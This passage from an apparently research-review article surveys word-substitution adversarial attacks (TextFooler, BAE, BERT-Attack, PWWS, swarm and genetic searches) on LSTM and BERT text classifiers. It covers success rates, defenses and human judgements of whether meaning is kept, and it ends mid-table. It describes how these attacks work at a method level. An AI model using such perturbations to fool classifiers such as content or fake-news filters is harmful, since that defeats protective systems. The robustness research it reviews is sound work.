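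One published example of a TextFooler attack uses a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the LSTM's classification changed from negative to positive.

### TextFooler's results

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each of five classification datasets. These were the IMDB and Yelp reviews, MR (single sentences from film reviews), AG (news items labelled by topic, with four topics) and Fake (news articles labelled real or fake). The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, with the success rate calculated from each pair.

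| Dataset | LSTM accuracy | BERT accuracy | Success rate, LSTM / BERT | Words changed, LSTM / BERT | Queries, LSTM / BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 | 96% / 87% | 14.9% / 16.7% | 126 / 166 |
| IMDB | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 99.7% / 85% | 5.1% / 6.1% | 666 / 1,134 |
| Yelp | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 | 98% / 93% | 10.6% / 13.9% | 629 / 827 |
| AG | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 | 96% / 87% | 18.6% / 22.0% | 273 / 357 |
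| Fake | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 | 83% / 80% | 10.1% / 11.7% | 3,343 / 4,403 |

BERT did better than the LSTM on every dataset, but the attack still succeeded on at least 80% of the inputs BERT had classified correctly. The attack needed more queries to defeat BERT and had to change slightly more words, about a third of a word more on MR, where the average sentence has 20 words.

Jin and colleagues observed that more accurate models were generally harder to attack, but accuracy can't fully explain BERT's advantage. On IMDB, the accuracy of BERT and the LSTM differed by only 1.1 points before the attack and by 13.3 points after it.

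The Fake results are less informative about the models than the other results. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a model classify a real article as fake and much harder to do the reverse. All three classifiers therefore kept a fair amount of accuracy, with the LSTM and BERT close to each other.

The paper reports BERT's accuracy on Yelp falling from 95.6% to 6.8% in the text but from 97.0% to 6.6% in the table. Both sets of figures give an attack success rate of about 93%.

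BERT had little or no advantage on inference. On this task, Jin and colleagues compared it with InferSent and ESIM, two older LSTM-based systems, and altered only the hypothesis. SNLI is an inference dataset based on image captions, and the MNLI figures are for test text of the same types as the training text.

| Model | SNLI accuracy | SNLI success rate | MNLI accuracy | MNLI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
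| InferSent | 84.3 → 3.5 | 96% | 70.9 → 6.7 | 91% |
| ESIM | 86.5 → 5.1 | 94% | 77.6 → 7.7 | 90% |
| BERT | 89.4 → 4.0 | 96% | 85.1 → 9.6 | 89% |

With 1,000 examples, the one-point difference between ESIM and BERT on SNLI could easily be due to chance. The average SNLI hypothesis has eight words, and TextFooler changed one or two of them. A single noun often decides whether a caption implies a hypothesis, so there may be little else in the sentence for a better model to use. Jin and colleagues acknowledged that some replacements also change the correct answer. For example, "a kid is running" may follow from a caption when "a girl is running" does not.

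The results also depend on which sentence is attacked. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports results for TextFooler on premises, which are longer than hypotheses. BERT still had 20.8% accuracy on SNLI in that setting, even though the attack changed a third of the words.

### Replacements from BERT itself

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, replaced the fixed synonym list with BERT's predictions. They argued that word vectors without context produce awkward choices, such as "broke" for "poor" in a sentence about poor restaurant service. BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting them, much as TextFooler does, then masks each important word and uses a pretrained BERT to predict replacements.

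An antonym can fit a gap in a sentence as well as a synonym can, so BAE filters the 50 most likely words by part of speech and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. For sentiment tasks, it also removes antonyms. Other versions of the attack insert new words next to the important ones, which makes them stronger but less like synonym replacement.

Garg and Ramakrishnan also reran TextFooler on their own models. The BAE columns below are for the version that only replaces words.

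| Dataset | Before attack, LSTM / BERT | TextFooler, LSTM / BERT | BAE, LSTM / BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 88.0 / 96.0 | 31.0 / 30.0 | 21.0 / 36.0 |
| Yelp | 85.0 / 95.0 | 28.0 / 27.0 | 20.0 / 31.0 |
| IMDB | 82.0 / 85.0 | 20.0 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 46.0 |
| MR | 81.2 / 85.3 | 25.5 / 30.7 | 24.2 / 44.1 |
| MPQA (opinion phrases) | 89.4 / 90.7 | 48.5 / 36.2 | 45.7 / 43.9 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 91.9 / 97.0 | 58.5 / 69.5 | 50.2 / 77.2 |
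| TREC (question types) | 90.2 / 97.6 | 42.4 / 42.8 | 32.4 / 37.2 |

Under TextFooler, BERT was ahead on IMDB, MR and Subj, about level on Amazon, Yelp and TREC, and well behind on MPQA, a much weaker result than in the original experiments.

The ties on Amazon and Yelp are poor evidence that the two models were equally robust. Those datasets and IMDB had only 100 test sentences each. At 30% accuracy, that gives a standard error of 4.6 points, so the models' true accuracies could differ by ten points in either direction despite a tie. The models also had only 900 training sentences. All three datasets contain single sentences, not the full reviews that Jin and colleagues used.

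By contrast, chance can't explain a 12-point deficit on MPQA, which had 1,060 test items. The items average just over three words, so BERT has almost no context to draw on when one word changes.

The LSTM's input vectors may also have helped it withstand TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan used synonym-tuned vectors, the same kind that TextFooler uses to choose replacements, so a replacement gives the network nearly the same input as the original word. Jin and colleagues' LSTM used ordinary GloVe vectors.

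This probably isn't the main reason the two papers disagree, though. After-attack accuracy on MR was higher in the rerun than in the original experiments for both models, by 22 points for the LSTM and 19 points for BERT. Most of the change seems to come from something that affected both, such as a stricter sentence filter.

### Is an attack built on BERT a fair test of BERT?

BAE was stronger than TextFooler against the LSTM on six of the seven datasets but weaker against BERT on six of the seven. Garg and Ramakrishnan's explanation was that the BERT classifier began as the same pretrained network that proposes BAE's replacements, so words that this network predicts for a gap may hardly change the classifier's internal representation.

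If they are right, BAE overstates BERT's robustness. BAE's replacement words are ones BERT predicts would fit the same context, and a classifier built on BERT probably treats many of them alike. BERT did better relative to the LSTM under BAE than under TextFooler on all seven datasets. On Amazon, it was one point behind under TextFooler and 15 points ahead under BAE.

However, TextFooler isn't neutral in this comparison either. It may be too weak a test of the LSTM, which uses synonym-tuned vectors, and this could account for part of the swing. Testing an LSTM with ordinary GloVe vectors in the same setup would have helped to separate the two explanations.

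BERT-Attack, the method from Li, Ma and colleagues, also draws its replacements from BERT, but it doesn't hide the original word. They argued that hiding "cat" in "I like the cat" would leave BERT with no information to rule out "dog", a bad replacement. With the original word visible, the predictions should stay closer to it.

On IMDB, BERT-Attack showed the opposite pattern to BAE. It was stronger than TextFooler against BERT, leaving 11.4% accuracy compared with 13.6%, but weaker against the LSTM, leaving 10.2% compared with 0.3%. On Yelp, it was slightly stronger than TextFooler against both models, leaving the LSTM with 1.1% accuracy and BERT with 5.1%.

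So a shared origin does not reliably protect BERT. It still calls for caution, because its effect is hard to predict and could favor either model. A comparison is easier to interpret when it uses a dictionary that neither model used in training.

### Stronger searches

TextFooler's search is greedy: it settles on one replacement, moves to the next word and never goes back, so it may miss replacements that only work together. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, compared greedy search with particle swarm optimization. Their swarm search keeps 60 altered versions of a sentence and, for up to 20 rounds, moves them towards the best versions found so far, with some random changes.

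The attacks targeted a BiLSTM with GloVe vectors and a BERT classifier, using 1,000 correctly classified inputs from each dataset. One source of replacements was WordNet, a dictionary of English synonyms. Another was HowNet, which describes each word sense by a set of basic units of meaning. With HowNet, one word could replace another if they had senses with the same units. HowNet offered 11 to 14 replacements per word, and WordNet about three.

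| Attack success rate, BiLSTM / BERT | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, greedy | 87.2 / 73.0 | 73.3 / 64.6 | 57.7 / 52.7 |
| WordNet, swarm | 98.7 / 96.2 | 79.2 / 80.9 | 61.8 / 62.6 |
| HowNet, greedy | 95.2 / 80.5 | 87.7 / 74.8 | 70.4 / 66.3 |
| HowNet, swarm | 100.0 / 98.7 | 93.8 / 91.2 | 73.4 / 78.9 |

BERT did better than the BiLSTM in every greedy comparison, including those with a third word source based on static vectors. Swarm search removed nearly all of that advantage, and with HowNet on SNLI it succeeded more often against BERT. (Two of the nine rows in the original table are identical, probably because of a copying error. The table above leaves both out.)

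This suggests that many greedy attacks on BERT failed because the search missed harmful combinations of replacements that did exist. It may have missed them because greedy search needs each replacement to lower the model's confidence a little. If BERT stays confident until two or three words change together, single replacements give the search no guidance. Zang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

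An attack that doesn't use the model's confidence gives this some support. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) assumes that the attacker sees only the model's chosen label. The method replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms, stopping when the label changes. It then restores as many original words as it can while keeping the wrong label. Finally, a genetic algorithm combines and modifies the altered texts to make them as similar to the original as possible.

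This attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% under TextFooler on the same 1,000 reviews. It changed only 3.1% of the words, about half as many as TextFooler, so TextFooler had missed errors that fewer replacements could cause. The LSTM's accuracy was already 0.3% under TextFooler and fell only to 0.2%, so BERT's lead over it shrank from 13.3 points to 0.9.

The lead also shrank on MR, Yelp and AG, but it grew from 1.6 points to 3.8 on Yahoo, a dataset of questions in ten topics. On inference, BERT again finished within about a point of InferSent and ESIM. However, Maheshwary and colleagues set no minimum similarity, so their attack could make changes that TextFooler's filter would have rejected.

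Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) controlled for this problem better than anyone else in the period. In *Searching for a Search Method*, they ran every search with the same code and filters, and criticized earlier papers for often changing the search and the set of allowed replacements at the same time. The table compares swarm search with TextFooler's search, which ranks words by how much deleting them changes the model's prediction.

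| Attack success rate, LSTM / BERT | Deletion ranking | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| MR, synonym-tuned vectors | 36.2 / 17.0 | 39.0 / 21.8 |
| MR, WordNet | 72.0 / 54.0 | 76.6 / 65.4 |
| MR, HowNet | 80.2 / 53.6 | 89.0 / 82.4 |
| Yelp, synonym-tuned vectors | 49.1 / 33.7 | 54.9 / 47.2 |
| Yelp, WordNet | 75.3 / 54.3 | 84.4 / 74.9 |
| Yelp, HowNet | 95.2 / 91.9 | 98.8 / 96.6 |

The stronger search narrowed the gap between BERT and the LSTM in all six rows. With HowNet on MR, the gap fell from 27 points to 7. But BERT stayed ahead in every row, and the gap remained large where the filters left few replacements. These results are the best evidence that weak searches don't fully explain BERT's advantage over an LSTM.

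They also show that the choice of filter made a far bigger difference than the choice between BERT and an LSTM. Jin and colleagues' attack succeeded on 87% of BERT's correct answers on MR. Yoo and colleagues used the same search and the same kind of vectors, but required a similarity of at least 0.9 for both words and sentences, and their success rate was 17%.

One of their filters could have favored BERT. For replacements from the synonym-tuned vectors and HowNet, they measured sentence similarity with BERTScore, which compares the representations a pretrained network gives to two texts. Such a filter may remove the replacements that would disturb a BERT classifier. But for replacements from WordNet they used the Universal Sentence Encoder, and BERT's lead was about as large.

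### Rare words

Two papers reported much larger advantages for pretrained models. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, attacked a BiLSTM and BERT with PWWS, a greedy method that chooses each replacement by its effect on the model's confidence. Under attack on IMDB, the BiLSTM's accuracy was 1.8% and BERT's was 40.7%. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, ran the same attack and reported accuracies of 1.6% for an LSTM and 41.0% for RoBERTa.

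Mozes and colleagues noticed that the attacks tended to replace common words with rare ones. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, the words it replaced were about twelve times as frequent in the training data as their substitutes, based on average log frequency. In the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", for example, it replaced adjectives with "impertinent" and "odoriferous".

They then tried to recover the lost accuracy by replacing rare words with more common words of similar meaning. This raised the LSTM's accuracy on the attacked IMDB reviews from 1.6% to 57.1% and RoBERTa's from 41.0% to 75.4%. They didn't need to know which words the attack had changed, so rarity alone accounts for much of the LSTM's weakness.

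Pretraining is a plausible explanation for the difference between the models. If "odoriferous" never appears in the labelled examples, an LSTM can use only what the word's static vector has in common with those of familiar words, and it lacks even that if the word has no vector. RoBERTa's pretraining exposed it to many more rare words in context, and it can build up an unfamiliar word from smaller pieces. Mozes and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their LSTM was also about ten points less accurate than RoBERTa on unaltered IMDB reviews.

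Words outside the models' vocabulary may partly explain why the results vary so much between papers. Zang and colleagues excluded such words from their replacements, which removed one of the LSTM's main weaknesses, and found much smaller gaps between models. But the papers differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

When Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements about as frequent as the original words, the attacks became much less effective. They pointed out that this restriction also left the attacker with fewer words to choose from. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the drop came from avoiding rare words.

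### Differences between datasets

BERT's lead also varied between datasets when a single paper used the same attacks on each. Wang and colleagues tested 200 correctly classified examples from each of three datasets. Under a genetic attack, BERT led the BiLSTM by 39 points on IMDB, 28 on AG and less than 3 on Yahoo. The Yahoo difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

TextFooler's results on Yahoo were also close, at 16.6% for the LSTM and 18.2% for BERT in Maheshwary and colleagues' table. Pretraining therefore added little robustness there under two unrelated attacks. This is probably because Yahoo has ten topics, some of which overlap, so an attacker can succeed by getting a question misclassified as any neighboring topic. A film review, by contrast, has only one wrong label and usually contains several words that are evidence against it.

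A long review gives the attacker more words to change, but it also leaves the model with more evidence after each change. On very short inputs, such as MPQA phrases and SNLI hypotheses, one replacement can remove most of the evidence. Those are the datasets on which BERT had no advantage or did worse.

### How far the figures can be compared

Four papers report results for the 2018 genetic attack against BERT on IMDB. Zang and colleagues reported a success rate of 87.5%, so BERT kept about one in eight of its correct answers. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) reported an after-attack accuracy of 16.4%. Wang and colleagues reported 40.7%, and Li, Ma and colleagues reported 45.7% on only 50 examples.

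The results range from roughly 12% to 46% for nominally the same attack, model and dataset, which is a wider spread than most of the gaps between BERT and an LSTM. The papers used different limits on word distance, different samples and different review lengths. Zang and colleagues, for example, used only inputs of 10 to 100 words, while the average IMDB review has more than 200. Comparing BERT's figure from one paper with an LSTM's from another would be meaningless.

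Even within one paper, the limits on an attack's word replacements can change how the models compare. Zang and colleagues' genetic attack succeeded about equally often against the BiLSTM and BERT on SST-2, at 67.7% and 66.2%. When they relaxed its limits on word distance and fluency, the rates rose to 90.3% and 83.5%. BERT was now clearly harder to attack, but the looser limits also let through more replacements that changed the correct label.

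On sentiment and news topics, BERT or RoBERTa nearly always kept more accuracy than the LSTM, whichever attack the researchers used. The exceptions mostly involved very short inputs, small samples or population-based searches. The size of the difference was less consistent than its direction.

### A synonym table compared with pretraining

Wang and colleagues' paper was mainly about a defense, but its results also provide a comparison for the benefit of pretraining. They grouped words that lie close together in synonym-tuned vectors, replaced every word in a group with one common member before the model saw the text, and then trained the models as usual. For instance, "spotless" and "flawless" might both become "perfect", so swapping one for the other would not change the model's input.

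| IMDB accuracy under PWWS | Ordinary training | With synonym groups |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 1.8 | 76.1 |
| BERT | 40.7 | 89.3 |

A BiLSTM with this simple table scored 35 points higher than an ordinary BERT classifier. The table lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.6 points for the BiLSTM and 2.8 for BERT. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* reported a similar improvement for BERT from a different defense, which trains the model on mixtures of synonym vectors chosen to mislead it. BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%.

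The comparison somewhat favors the table, because Wang and colleagues built both its groups and the attacker's synonym lists from the same vectors. The table therefore already covered most of the replacements, and an attacker with a different dictionary would probably do better. Still, merging these words raised the BERT classifier's accuracy under attack by almost 50 points, which could not have happened if pretraining had taught it to treat them as interchangeable.

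## Whether the attacks kept the meaning

A synonym attack exposes an error only if the altered text still calls for the original answer, so the attackers had people check samples of their output. Jin and colleagues gave two university-educated native English speakers 100 sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI that TextFooler had altered. The judges' labels for the original and altered sentences agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. They also marked each pair as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), averaging 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. On a five-point scale for grammar, the altered sentences scored only about 0.2 points below the originals.

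The MR sentences came from attacks on the LSTM and only the SNLI sentences came from attacks on BERT, so the paper includes no human check of the sentiment attacks on BERT. Jin and colleagues also listed some typical errors. One attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows the ransom money, and another changed "is biking" to "is motorcycle".

Garg and Ramakrishnan did check attacks on BERT, by having three annotators label the sentiment of a shuffled mix of original and altered texts from three datasets. The annotators were correct on 90% to 96% of the originals, 79% to 83% of TextFooler's texts and 84% to 85% of those from BAE's replacement-only version. BAE's texts also read more naturally, scoring 3.9 out of 5 on two of the datasets, compared with 3.2 and 3.4 for TextFooler.

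Nobody asked these annotators whether the meaning had stayed the same. In one review, BAE changed "Our server was great" to "Our server was decent", which is still positive but much weaker praise. The version of BAE that also inserts words scored higher on automatic similarity than the replacement-only version, but people rated its output lower. Garg and Ramakrishnan concluded that the automatic score was a poor substitute for human judgement.

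### Asking about meaning directly

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people more directly whether the attacks kept the meaning. They took 100 successful TextFooler attacks on BERT from each of IMDB, Yelp and MR, and collected ten judgements per attack. The judges saw both versions with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 to 5. Morris and colleagues had proposed 4, "agree", as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28, only slightly above "not sure", and the 2018 genetic attack, which they ran against an LSTM, averaged 2.70.

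TextFooler increased the number of grammatical errors in half of its texts, according to an automatic grammar checker. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Judges asked whether MR sentences were real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference between 0.91 and 3.28. Two twenty-word sentences that differ in three words are similar in an obvious sense, even if one of those words reverses the verdict. Morris and colleagues noted that a ready-made questionnaire on the crowdsourcing site, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", favors synonym attacks for this reason. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, added that people comparing two long documents are unlikely to look closely at a few changed words.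 Highlighting the changed words and asking about them makes the judges consider what the attack did.

On MR alone, TextFooler scored 3.37 out of 5 for preserving meaning, which is 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That is far below 0.91, but the two studies also used different judges and attacked different models. Neither study reported results for both questions on the same sentences, so the effect of the questions' wording alone is unknown.

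Some of the changed answers may not have been errors. One MR review praised "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". TextFooler replaced "powerful" with "pompous" and "intrigue" with "plots", and BERT switched from positive to negative, as many human readers would have done.

### Stricter limits

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but based its limits on human judgements. They chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9 after people had rated pairs of words. They report TextFooler's own limit as 0.5, as do Hauser and colleagues, but the paper that introduced TextFooler gives 0.7. For sentence similarity, they generated altered texts at five levels and chose 0.98, a level at which judges on average agreed that the meaning survived. They also rejected any replacement that the grammar checker flagged.

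| Dataset | Meaning score out of 5, original → strict limits | Attack success rate against BERT, original → strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0 → 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3 |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6 |
| SNLI | — | 94.5 → 7.2 |
| MNLI | — | 95.1 → 14.8 |

An attack with a success rate of 85.0% would lower a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 13.5%, while one with a success rate of 13.9% would lower it to 77.5%.

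Most of the change came from the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the others, the success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%. Removing only the sentence limit gave 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check gave 15.0%. A weak search does not explain the low rates either. On MR, a genetic algorithm used more than 4,400 queries per input instead of 27, but raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

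The inference results are less certain, because nobody judged the altered SNLI and MNLI examples. Morris and colleagues reused limits they had chosen on reviews, where a small shift in meaning often doesn't change the label. In inference, the same shift can change the correct answer.

Hauser and colleagues found that much of TextFooler's success depended on comparing each new version with the partly altered text. When they compared each version with the original text instead and kept TextFooler's limits, the success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on short Yelp reviews.

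### Rating each replacement

Hauser and colleagues also had people judge individual word replacements made by four attacks on BERT. They showed 100 replacements per attack, each in a short window of surrounding text with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each replacement preserved the fragment's meaning. A replacement counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

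| Attack | Average rating out of 7 | Valid replacements | Estimated share of successful attacks that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

BAE had the lowest rating even though its sentence filter was the strictest of the four attacks, so the filter evidently let through many words that fit the gap but changed the sentence's meaning.

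The last column is a calculation. Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every replacement in it was valid. Let v be the share of valid replacements and p(i) the share of attacks that change i words. Then

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) · vⁱ

With TextFooler's v of 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% (0.24²) for two words and 1.4% for three. Most attacks changed at least three words. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training sets, only 26% of the altered Yelp reviews and 11% of the altered news items differed from the original by one or two words. They averaged these chances, weighted by how often attacks changed each number of words, to get their main result, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

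The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent, which they are not. Suppose 40% of replacements are valid in half the texts and 8% in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 8.3% of two-word attacks are valid instead of 5.8%. If some texts offer better synonyms than others, as seems likely, the formula's figure is too low.

Hauser and colleagues argued that their estimate was more likely to be too high. Three of the four attacks choose the most similar word for the final replacement, so earlier replacements tend to be worse than average. They also expected readers to object more to several changes together than to each one alone. Both arguments are reasonable, but Hauser and colleagues measured neither effect. The assumption can have only a limited effect, though. If every attack changed the same number of words, at most 24% of TextFooler's attacks could be valid, however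 the valid replacements were distributed.

The definition of validity is more open to dispute. A threshold of 5 is not demanding, since 4 is "neutral", and a threshold of 6 would have cut TextFooler's valid replacements to 12%. But requiring every replacement to pass is strict for a long text, where one odd word may hardly affect the overall meaning. Nobody in this study rated complete altered texts, so the 96% to 99% figure is an estimate that depends on this definition, rather than a count of texts that people rejected.

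### How many replacements were synonyms

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) checked the replacements against a dictionary instead of asking judges. It examined about 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news items to fool BERT. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, which lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores which sense the text uses. For "recommend" in the review "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the right sense and "urge" under another.

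Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms in the wrong sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word.

WordNet is an imperfect standard, because people may accept a replacement that it doesn't list. Software also chose the sense of each original word, and any mistakes would have put some good synonyms in the wrong group. Still, the result is close to the human ratings of PWWS, in which Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted 21% of replacements when they saw only the two words and 13% when they saw them in context. Context would lower acceptance in this way if many of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in some other sense.

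The other attacks started with even worse lists of candidate words. Among the 30 nearest words in the synonym-tuned vectors that TextFooler uses, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms that matched the original word's sense in the text and 1.01 that matched a different sense. BERT's 30 best predictions for a hidden word included, on average, 0.08 synonyms with the right sense and 0.06 antonyms. The filters were bad at picking out the few good candidates. The sentence encoder gave texts with antonyms nearly the same similarity scores as texts with synonyms.

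These findings also raise doubts about the strict version of TextFooler. Word similarity tends to be higher between forms of the same word than between true synonyms, so raising the minimum similarity favors changes such as a wrong verb ending. The grammar checker often misses these. Chiang and Lee planted an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms in each of about a thousand correct news items, but the checker reported only 0.97 errors per item. Some of the attacks that survived the strict limits were therefore probably ungrammatical. These attacks still count against BERT in one respect, because a wrong verb ending seldom changes the meaning.

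### Same sentiment, different meaning

A good reply to these criticisms is that a sentiment classifier only has to report the sentiment, which an altered review can keep while losing some of its meaning. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, using 170 full-length IMDB reviews and a RoBERTa classifier. TextFooler fooled the classifier on 99.4% of the reviews. Independent raters found that 93% of those altered reviews kept the original sentiment, not counting texts whose average rating was exactly neutral. The figure for BAE was 82%.

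So for about nine reviews in ten, TextFooler found a version that people still classified correctly but RoBERTa misclassified. In one review, it changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". Raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. A judge would accept this change if asked about sentiment but reject it if asked whether it preserved the meaning.

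In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked a group of 378 people to judge the sentiment of texts altered by attacks on DistilBERT, and how well the attacks preserved meaning. The texts had at most 50 words. Participants gave the correct sentiment for 88.8% of the originals and 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they rated TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, where 2 meant "somehow" and 3 meant "almost".

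BAE did much worse, with a meaning score of 1.7 and 55.4% correct labels, far below the 82% to 85% in the two earlier studies and close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Shorter texts could explain the difference from the IMDB result, but Garg and Ramakrishnan also used short texts, so the cause is unclear.

The studies of TextFooler agree more than their headlines suggest. People usually recover the original sentiment but are undecided about whether the meaning is the same. TextFooler's results are therefore strong evidence that BERT and related models misclassify reviews that people still understand, but much weaker evidence about paraphrase, which requires the meaning to stay the same.

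Some failures remain even when only attacks that keep the meaning are counted. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" turned BERT's answer from negative to positive. Mozes and colleagues had 43 crowdworkers attack RoBERTa by hand, with instructions to preserve meaning and grammar. The workers changed RoBERTa's answer on 48.8% of the reviews, but only 58% of those kept their sentiment, or about 28% of all the reviews. The successful attacks that kept the sentiment took an average of 10.9 queries, compared with 515 for TextFooler, so finding an error did not require an exhaustive search. The workers often failed to keep the sentiment, which suggests that the task is hard even for someone who understands the text.

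Strict limits can be wrong in the other direction too. Hauser and colleagues objected that the limits set by Morris and colleagues exclude many replacements that people accept, because a word pair can score below 0.9 and still be a good match. They tried several looser combinations, always comparing the altered text with the original:

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
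|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Small changes in the limits on replacements can halve the attacks' success rate, and no single setting separates valid replacements from invalid ones. The evidence supports only a range for BERT's vulnerability to valid synonym attacks, well below 85% but above zero.

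### AdvGLUE

Another response was to have people filter the attacks afterwards. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark of 4,978 test items from five language-understanding tasks. Five annotators labelled each machine-made rewording, which stayed in only if at least four chose the original label. ELECTRA, a pretrained Transformer from 2020, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary versions of the tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. RoBERTa fell from 91.44 to 50.21, and DeBERTa, which scored highest on AdvGLUE, fell from 92.67 to 60.86.

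However, more than half of AdvGLUE has nothing to do with paraphrase. The following shares come from the published counts:

| Kind of item | Items | Share | ELECTRA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacements meant as synonyms | 1,251 | 25% | 43 to 48 |
| Rewritten sentence structure | 672 | 13% | 43 |
| Mixed word changes, including typos | 362 | 7% | 47 |
| Typos | 933 | 19% | 45 |
| Distracting text added | 1,013 | 20% | 33 |
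| Written by people or from templates | 747 | 15% | 26 to 53 |

Synonym replacements and rewritten sentences together make up 39% of the benchmark, or 46% with the mixed changes. ELECTRA's scores on these parts were slightly above its overall average, so the typos and distractions don't account for its low result.

How Wang and colleagues selected the rewordings matters more. They generated them by attacking BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa ensemble, and kept only those that caused errors in all three. The scores therefore measure accuracy on rewordings already known to cause errors, not how often a rewording causes one. BERT and RoBERTa were almost guaranteed to score low. ELECTRA was not used in the selection, so its result is more informative. It indicates that different pretrained models share many weaknesses.

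AdvGLUE's own breakdown doesn't support its claim that about 90% of attack examples are invalid or ambiguous. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples for failing to fool the other models or changing more than 15% of the words, neither of which makes an example invalid. Human annotators then rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the examples they saw, because they disagreed about the label or because it had changed. They confirmed only the label, so the examples they kept may not be faithful paraphrases.

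### The missing LSTMs

Morris and colleagues ran their strict attack only against BERT, Hauser and colleagues also tested only BERT, and AdvGLUE's results cover only pretrained Transformers. These studies greatly reduce the estimate of how fragile BERT was, but they provide little evidence of how much more robust it was than older models, because the same limits on the attacks would presumably have protected an LSTM too.

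Yoo and colleagues' experiment with tighter filters comes closest to a strict comparison. BERT's lead over the LSTM on MR was larger with these filters than with TextFooler's original limits, although nobody checked the altered texts by hand.

Invalid examples may also have lowered BERT's measured robustness more than the LSTM's. On all five classification datasets in Jin and colleagues' results, the altered texts were less similar to the originals when the target was BERT. The average similarity scores were 0.57 for BERT and 0.63 for the LSTM on AG News, and 0.74 and 0.79 on Yelp. If people had rejected more of the texts aimed at BERT, removing those texts would have widened its lead over the LSTM. But the similarity score is only a crude measure of whether meaning was kept, and Jin and colleagues did not have judges compare the two sets.

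## Edits not aimed at the model being tested

A synonym attack queries the classifier to find a wording that causes an error, so a successful attack shows only that at least one such wording exists. People who write reviews don't choose their words this way, and their chance of causing an error depends on how common such wordings are among those people actually use. *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) described a procedure that can measure either. It scores the model on a set of altered versions of each input and takes either the mean or the lowest score.

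Choosing edits without using the tested model also makes comparisons between BERT and an LSTM fairer, because both can receive the same altered texts. TextFooler generates a separate set of texts for each model it attacks, and those for BERT differed more from the originals. However, edits chosen without using the model can still be unlike anything a person would write.

### Random replacements

Jin and colleagues ran a version of TextFooler that picked words at random instead of ranking them by importance. It changed the same share of words as the full attack.

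| BERT's accuracy | MR | AG | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
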